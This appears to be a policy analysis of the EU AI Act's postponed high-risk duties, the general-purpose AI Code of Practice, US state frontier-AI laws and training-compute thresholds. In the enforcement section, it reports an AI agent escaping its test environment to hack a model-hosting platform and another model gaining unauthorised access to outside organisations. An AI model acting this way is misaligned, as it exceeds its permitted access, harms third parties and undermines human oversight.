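Without a standard, a company can still argue that its AI system complies, but the work costs more and the result is less certain. EU legislators responded by giving companies more time. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start of duties for a company selling recruitment software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for a toy maker from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the recruitment software duties were due to start.

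The Commission had instead proposed that the duties start only once standards or other help were ready, with a final deadline in case that took too long.

### Four ways to time a duty

Legislators can set a fixed date for a duty to start, make the date depend on the standards, combine the two, or start the duty at once and enforce it gently. The table shows when the recruitment company's duties would start under each option, depending on when the Commission confirmed that enough support was available. The dates that depend on this confirmation use the six months' notice in the Commission's proposal.

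| Timing rule | Support ready on 1 March 2027 | Support ready on 1 September 2027 | Support ready on 1 March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date (the adopted Omnibus) | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Dependent date, no final deadline | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2029 |
| Dependent date with a final deadline (the Commission's proposal) | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
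| Immediate duty, lenient enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

A fixed date lets legislators control when legal duties begin. It also gives companies a reason to lend experts to the standards committee, because they will have to prove compliance without a presumption of conformity if the standards are late. The standards bodies and the Commission risk embarrassment if they miss the date, but face no penalty.

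This pressure works only if people believe the date. Legislators have already moved it once, and a company that expects them to move it again has less reason to prepare. The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by late March 2027 to delay the December duties. The standardisation request expires at the end of February, so by then the Commission should have a good idea of which standards will be missing.

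If the start of the legal duties depends entirely on the standards, the people who write and approve the standards control the timing. Some experts on JTC 21, the committee writing them, work for companies that will bear the duties. The committee works by consensus, so every month of disagreement would give those companies another month without duties. There is no evidence that anybody has stalled the committee on purpose, and the novelty of the subject and the late final text of the Act explain much of the delay. But a law shouldn't give companies a reason to stall. The Commission could break a deadlock by adopting common specifications, although it would then set both the rules and the date they take effect.

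A final deadline limits what anyone can gain by stalling. Until then, the Commission controls the timing, as it did when it postponed the cybersecurity duties for radio equipment. This would give companies a reason to lobby the Commission not to confirm that the support is ready. The Commission would also be judging its own work, because some of the support is its own guidance.

Under the fourth rule, the duty starts on time and the authorities decide how strictly to enforce it. The AI Act has some of the tools for this. Member states can provide for warnings instead of fines. The AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, can close a case if the company makes binding commitments to comply. Companies would have to start preparing at once, and slow work by standards bodies would not delay the duty.

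But leniency depends on the authority, and it may not last. The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement, so a company it left alone in 2027 could still face a fine in 2031. National authorities might also differ, with one accepting an honest attempt at testing and another demanding complete documentation. In 2026 some countries had not yet set up their authorities, so the duties would have gone unenforced there.

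### How the dependent date disappeared

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision confirming that measures to support compliance, such as harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, were available. The duties would start six months after the decision for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and twelve months after it for the regulated products in Annex I, such as toys. If the Commission made no decision in time, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

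The Commission might have started the duties based on its own guidelines, because the proposal did not specifically require standards to be ready first. Its decision could not have changed the start date for recruitment software if it came after 2 June 2027, or for toys if it came after 2 August 2027.

In Parliament, one member from the centre-right group and one from the liberal group led the work. Their draft report of 5 February, *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening* (Kokalari and McNamara, 2026), supported the postponement because the standards, guidance and assessment arrangements were late. But it replaced the Commission's trigger with fixed dates for legal certainty and predictability. It also added a recital calling on the Commission to have the support measures ready in time.

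An annex to the draft lists the organisations whose input the two members used: AI Sweden, the start-up lobby Allied for Startups, the appliance industry group Applia, the French AI company Mistral and Ireland's media regulator. No consumer or civil rights group is on the list.

Industry disagreed about the trigger. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted the same two fixed dates, Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament. According to the European Outdoor Group, the sporting goods federation FESI also wanted to remove the condition, though it had asked for a single deadline for both annexes.

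SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued instead that small firms must be able to rely on standards and official guidance before the duties apply, and that the law should link the two. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, also supported the link.

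A small firm has good reason to prefer the link, because it can less easily afford the lawyers and engineers needed to show compliance without standards. A large company can pay for that work and may care more about having a date to plan around. But this doesn't explain the telecoms groups' position, since many of their members are very large.

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 13 March. It contained the same fixed dates as the draft report, and Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* described it as putting the brakes on the Commission's ambitions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. It too gave predictability and legal certainty as its reasons, according to a press release carried by the Cyprus News Agency.

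Parliament and the Council wanted the same dates, so timing was not in dispute when they began negotiating. They reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records the remaining steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

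For the sake of certainty, Parliament and the Council fixed the dates at the Commission's final deadlines. This imposed the longest delay the Commission had proposed and removed the only way for the duties to start sooner. The practical loss may be small because, with the general accuracy standard still missing, the Commission could probably have acted before June 2027 only by relying on guidelines.

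### What recital 40 asks of the Commission

In Recital 40, the legislators attribute the new dates to the missing standards and guidance, delays in setting up national authorities, and a significant rise in implementation costs if the original date were kept. They also warn that, without timely support, authorities in different countries could interpret and apply the rules differently.

The recital's last sentence, a version of one that Kokalari and McNamara had added, states that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place "in due time". In the original proposal, late support would have delayed the duties, up to the final deadline. Now the duties will start whether or not the support exists. A recital can help a court interpret the law, but the Commission's failure to provide support would not excuse the recruitment company from complying in December 2027.

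The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". By the end of March 2026, Parliament and the Council had both replaced the proposal's timing rule with another option. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. Parliament had also asked in September 2025 for an impact assessment with every legislative proposal. An assessment might have drawn more attention to how the new dates affect products already on sale.

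### Systems that may never have to comply

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The ban on certain AI practices still applies to them, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the exemption has no end date.

Under recital 39, the exemption covers a "type and model", not just the individual units already sold. A company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling new units of the same design without meeting the new requirements or obtaining a certificate. The Commission's proposal had nearly identical wording.

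Suppose the recruitment company starts selling Program A in March 2027, and the program misses 40 of every 100 suitable applicants. The program would have had to meet the Act's requirements from its first day on sale under the original timetable, but the new one exempts it, and the company could still be selling it to private employers in 2032. A version intended for public job centres would have to comply by August 2030. A competitor that launches a better program in January 2028 must comply immediately.

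The postponement therefore delays the duties by sixteen months and permanently exempts any recruitment system that first goes on sale during those months and whose design then stays the same. This gives a company with a nearly finished product a reason to make its first sale by 1 December 2027.

The exemption also discourages companies from improving their systems. If the company redesigns Program A to find more suitable applicants, it may have to bring the whole system into line with the Act. Recital 39 doesn't explain how large a change must be to count as significant. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen surely isn't enough, but retraining the program on new CVs might be. A cautious company could therefore decide not to fix a known weakness.

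Many systems may not stay exempt for long, because software companies update their products often, and a program built on another company's language model may need substantial work when that company withdraws the model. The exemption will probably last longer for systems that rarely change, such as a simple scoring program that an employer installed years ago. Nobody knows how many systems will be exempt, and authorities will find them harder to count because they don't go through the Act's assessment procedures.

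A company that followed the law when it designed a system should not have to withdraw it overnight, and a small firm may be unable to afford a redesign. These concerns justify giving existing products a transition period, but not an indefinite exemption. Legislators set final dates when they extended the deadlines for medical devices with old certificates. In the Omnibus itself, they gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial. They settled on four months after the Commission had proposed six and Parliament three.

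### The case for waiting

Companies and the Commission argued for delay largely on grounds of cost. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The proposal put the total savings from all its measures at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Both ranges are €136 million wide, so all the uncertainty in the total seems to come from the timeline estimate.

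That uncertainty is understandable, because a delay mostly moves costs to a later year. The recruitment company will still have to pay to test its software, whether in 2026 or 2027. Waiting saves it money permanently only if it would otherwise have to do the work twice, first on its own reading of Article 15 and again after the standard appears. If the standard requires much the same tests, the company will have saved little.

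The argument from legal uncertainty is better. A provider that must choose its own accuracy threshold can act in good faith and still lose a dispute with an authority. Niestadt reports that Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable. Uneven enforcement makes the problem worse. The Portuguese authority might accept the company's software if it finds 80% of suitable applicants, while the Danish one might demand 90%.

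Standards would reduce both problems without removing them. The Commission's request allows an accuracy standard to leave the threshold to the provider. Under such a standard, the two authorities would examine the same procedure but could still disagree about the result. Waiting for it makes sense if the company mainly needs to know how to test and what to record, but less sense if it hopes to learn what score is good enough.

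In the Commission's consultation, business representatives called for a new timeline, while small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance instead of changes to the law. The Commission could have provided some of this without postponing any legal duties.

### The case against waiting

Civil society groups objected mainly on behalf of the people the duties protect. In the same consultation, non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed the need for a new timeline. The consumer organisation BEUC raised concerns about the delay, and Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl criticised it as part of "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The legal researcher Kamrul Faisal criticised the new deadlines and warned that the Omnibus could weaken safeguards.

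If biased hiring software rejects a woman in early 2027, she can still challenge the employer under data protection and equality law. But the AI Act would have required the provider to look for that bias before selling the software and to keep records that an authority could inspect. Without those records, she may never find out why the software rejected her.

The Commission expected the proposal to leave the Act's effect on fundamental rights unchanged, because it did not alter which systems the Act covers or what the Act requires of them. The written requirements do stay the same, but this reasoning leaves out people who apply for jobs during the extra sixteen months and those whom an exempt program will assess afterward.

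The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, took a more mixed position in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. Niestadt reports that they supported the general aim of solving the Act's implementation problems. They opposed the changes to staff training in AI and the removal of the duty to register systems that providers classify as not high-risk. They also wanted strict limits on using sensitive data to detect bias. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the Council's position reflects some of their concerns.

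The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the delay for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. If the requirements are the problem, the recruitment company will still face it in December 2027.

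Her argument and BEUC's lead to different remedies, but both suggest that moving the date was easier than the work that remains. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to finish the standards, set up the authorities and write the guidance. Under Recital 40, the Commission should see to this, but neither it nor the standards bodies face a penalty if it doesn't happen. The postponement also sets a precedent that rewards slow work, whatever caused it, because companies have now seen legislators delay the duties when the standards were late.

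Some postponement was still hard to avoid by late 2025. Few standards were close to completion, and some countries had no authority to enforce the duties, so keeping the August 2026 date would have burdened conscientious companies most. Legislators had less reason to extend the exemption along with the deadline. They could have postponed the duties to December 2027 and still required every system first sold after August 2026 to comply from the new date. The recruitment company would have had the same extra time to prepare, but it could not have escaped the duties by selling Program A early.

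## What fills the gap for general-purpose AI models?

Legislators postponed the duties for recruitment software and toys partly because the standards were late. They did not postpone them for developers of general-purpose AI models, although the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Since August 2025 these developers have mostly relied on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published three weeks before their duties began. The US states of California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

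### What the Code asks of developers

Independent experts drafted the Code in a process open to companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53 and are meant for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, covers the duties in Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

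The first two chapters are fairly simple. A signatory fills in a form describing its model, keeps old versions of that documentation for ten years after the model's release, and normally has 14 days to answer questions from companies that build on the model. It also adopts a copyright policy that respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

The safety chapter turns the four duties in Article 55 into ten commitments, which Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces in full. The main steps for a developer are:

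1. Write a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks, and notify the AI Office.
2. Identify the risks and describe how each could lead to harm.
3. Analyse each risk, partly by testing what the model can do.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead.
5. Add safeguards, and protect the model against theft.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, and keep the report up to date.
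7. Track serious incidents and report them.

The fourth step leaves the most to the developer. Suppose a company worries that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, so it gives 200 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half can use the model, and the other half can use only a search engine. In the first group 21 of 100 succeed, compared with 12 of 100 in the second, a rise of nine percentage points. If the company's criterion allows a rise of up to ten points, it can release the model. A rival with a limit of five points would have to add safeguards to the same model or hold it back. The Code requires both companies to set and apply a criterion, but doesn't specify the limit.

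The company also can't be sure it has met its own limit. With only 100 people in each group, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 19 points.

Outside evaluators provide some check on this. Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires independent external evaluations unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while the profession is so young. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, and the AI Office has held a workshop on the subject.

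Some commitments are much more specific. The law firm BCLP notes that signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A developer can skip the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

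Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Kroet (2025) reported. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, having announced in advance that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were also absent.

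### What a signature is worth

Articles 53(4) and 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, let providers rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Relying on a code is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant that presumption.

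| | Cited harmonised standard | Code of practice | Provider's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts in the European standards bodies | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office organises | The provider |
| What the Commission does | Cites it in the Official Journal | Publishes an assessment of its adequacy | Assesses the provider's case |
| Who has the burden of proof | The authority, for the duties the standard covers | The provider, with the Code as support | The provider |

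Suppose the Commission thinks a ten-point limit is too generous. If the developer had followed a cited standard that covered the choice of limit, the Commission would have to prove that the developer had fallen short of Article 55. A developer that followed the Code must itself justify the limit. The Code includes a warning to signatories that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

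Signing the Code still helps a company. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Given that opinion, the Commission would find it awkward to fault a company for using the Code's procedure, though it could still object to the limit the company chose. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

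The Omnibus limited the status the Code could gain. The Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the obligations and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still mentions an "approved code of practice", although the approval procedure has been removed. Under Recital 41, providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate, but for models with systemic risk the recital refers to Article 54(2), which covers providers' representatives in the EU, when the correct reference must be Article 55(2). A court would probably overlook both drafting errors.

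The AI Act lets providers rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published". The Act's first standard was published three months before the Commission cited it, and the presumption of conformity begins only with that citation. If the same happened with a standard for models, a literal reader could argue that providers could not rely on either the Code or the standard during those months.

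A company that doesn't sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta must do this for all its duties, and xAI for those on transparency and copyright. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

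The Commission can adopt binding common rules under Article 56(9) (reproduced by activeMind.legal) if it finds the Code inadequate, much as it can adopt common specifications for high-risk systems.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

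So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. On 11 September a spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

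In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

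It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exempts the tests. The Commission has a reasonable answer, because Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

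OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which commits them to track and report serious incidents throughout "the entire model lifecycle". But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so it cannot fine one for breaking a voluntary promise about a test the Act doesn't cover.

The incidents also showed how much the AI Office depends on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and two members of Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results, and to follow up its questions with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Critics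 of the Commission had already attacked the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reported in October (Uuk, 2026).

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a capability has become dangerous, which safeguards it uses, how it involves outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

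New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires companies to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

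California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's text closely, including this requirement, and Illinois used broadly the same model. A developer could explain that it organises its risk management around the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and uses its own tests for biological risks. Under these laws, it gains no presumption of compliance by following the NIST framework, and it probably breaks no rule by preferring something else, as long as its description is accurate.

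California comes closest to the European mechanism in its incident-reporting rules. The state can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with California's. The state can do this only if such a text exists.

An Illinois auditor in 2028 will therefore have plenty to check, mostly against the law's list and the company's promises. For the developer with the ten-point limit, the auditor could request the records of the volunteer test, confirm the 21 and 12 successes, and check whether the right person approved the release. The auditor could also assess security against an established standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, which many companies already use to protect information.

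If the framework had set the limit at 30 points, the same auditor would have no recognised standard for calling it too high. Financial auditors can rely on accounting standards, which define profit, so a company can't adopt its own definition. An auditor could use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, to check whether the company had a sensible process for choosing a limit, but the company would still choose the number.

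### Can companies be trusted to set their own limits?

A developer that sets its own limit has an interest in setting a high one. The state laws also give it a reason to be vague, because they mainly penalise broken promises, and a promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to enforce than a promise to stop at ten points. A company that finds its ten-point limit inconvenient can raise it to 20 if it publishes a justification. Publication should discourage this a little, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare frameworks, but it works best on companies that care what those readers think.

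The objection applies less directly in Europe. Independent experts wrote the Code's steps, and the Commission can reject a developer's limit under Article 55 even if the developer has followed its own framework perfectly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the safety chapter far more demanding than industry practice at the time. However, some members of the European Parliament complained that model providers had won concessions and that drafters had removed or weakened provisions at the last minute (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

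Defenders of this approach reply that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". European standards usually take years to write, and developers release new models every few months, so a standard could easily prescribe an outdated test. Developers might also train their models to pass it.

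A premature standard could also do more harm than a missing one. If the Commission cited a standard for biological risk and researchers then found a danger that its tests missed, developers that passed the tests would keep the presumption of conformity until the Commission restricted or withdrew the citation. Until then, the authority would have the burden of proof when it most needed to act quickly. People could die if the model can help someone make a weapon, whereas the same kind of mistake with recruitment software means that people miss out on interviews.

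This is a good argument against fixing the ten-point limit in a standard now, but a committee could still specify how many volunteers a test needs, how to report uncertainty, and whether evaluators should test the model with its safeguards switched off. With such rules, the AI Office could at least compare one company's nine-point result with another's, and an Illinois auditor could reject a test as too small to support the release. The authorities would also need staff who can repeat some of the tests, because even a well-designed test is little use if only the developer has seen the results.

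The Code could include rules like these much sooner than a standard could. The European Commission says the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should happen by the summer of 2027.

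## Which laws use training compute as a trigger, and what follows?

The safety chapter of the Code and the American state laws apply only to developers of the largest models. Legislators identify these models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

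Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much compute. The ten thousand chips would pass 10^23 in under three hours, 10^25 in less than twelve days, and 10^26 in about 116 days.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | "cumulative amount of computation" used for training "greater than 10^25" FLOP | Work that improves the model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" (recital 111) | A presumption of high-impact capabilities, notification and the duties in Article 55 |
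| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | "training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP", if the model generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text | Compute used to train the model | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose, so Article 53 applies |
| Commission guidelines, modified models | "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model" | Compute used for the modification | Whoever modified the model becomes a provider |
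| California, SB 53 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications | Basic reporting duties, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same wording as California's | As in California | Similar duties, with the same revenue test |
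| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Compute used in training | Reports to the federal government |

### The American threshold and the revenue test

The American figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to give the government their training plans, their measures against model theft, and their safety test results (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The order also set a threshold for large computing clusters, measured in operations per second, so a company might have to report a cluster before training anything on it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure for models eight months later.

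California's law adds a revenue test to the compute threshold. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines anyone who trains a model above the threshold as a "frontier developer" and gives all frontier developers basic reporting duties. A frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework only if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

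A developer that has only begun training counts as a frontier developer if it intends to use enough compute. But the developer itself must use, or intend to use, that much, so a start-up that lightly adapts somebody else's model probably doesn't become one.

The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). An amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definition of a frontier model given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial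 Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10^26 wording as California's.

Suppose a laboratory has spent $150 million training one model with more than 10^26 operations and earned $10 million last year. New York's original bill would have subjected it to the full set of duties, but the amended law subjects it only to the lighter ones, although the model is just as capable. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require another law.

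The audits that Illinois will require under SB 315 will probably fall on much the same companies.

### The Commission's thresholds for smaller and modified models

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, criteria that a small developer might struggle to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a training-compute figure of 10^23 FLOP.

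The Commission started from recital 98 of the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. Compute is useful because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number, so doubling both roughly quadruples the compute.

The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because its example models below that level came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research.

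The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions on both sides. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10^23. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these duties and will follow its own reading, so a provider that disagrees will probably have to defend its view.

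Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The new provider must document its changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

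Often the company won't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. In the example, the company's limit would fall by five-sixths, from 2 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make its customers subject to the provider's duties after much smaller modifications. This affects few companies so far, because the Commission expected few modifications to be large enough, but it expected the number to grow.

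### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

A model has systemic risk under the EU AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 creates a presumption that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Under *Article 52*, the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. This period starts when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. Companies reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run.

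Suppose a company plans to start training in March and calculates on 1 February that the model will take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 February and include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it.

If the estimate had been 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would not have had to notify yet, but it would have had to keep monitoring its compute. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. If the company decided in June to add another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25 and the company would have two weeks to notify.

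The threshold also affects developers who publish their models under a free and open-source licence. Article 53(2), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, exempts them from most of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. A developer whose open-source model crosses the threshold could therefore lose this exemption and also have to meet all the duties in Article 55.

The company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It could use test results, or forecast results if training hasn't finished, to show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. It could also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. If a model can explain how to make a weapon but refuses to, the company still has a risk to manage, and the refusals are part of how it manages that risk.

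The company bears the burden of proof and must provide arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the company a draft of its decision and let it respond. The duties apply in the meantime, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a company with a good case could spend months complying with duties that are later lifted. If the company succeeds, the duties end when the Commission informs it of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

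A company whose model is just above the threshold will probably find it easier each year to argue that the model is not high-impact. The Commission accepts that the level of capability that counts as high-impact will change as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a company that trained its model with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one that used 9 × 10^25.

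### Models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

The Commission bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. As listed in SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, they include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output the model handles, its test results, and its reach. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission must presume that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. A model trained with little compute could qualify this way if thousands of companies have built it into their products.

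After a designation, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. A provider that crossed the 10^25 threshold and failed to notify the Commission faces harsher rules. Its duties run from the day it crossed, and the Commission can fine it for not notifying.

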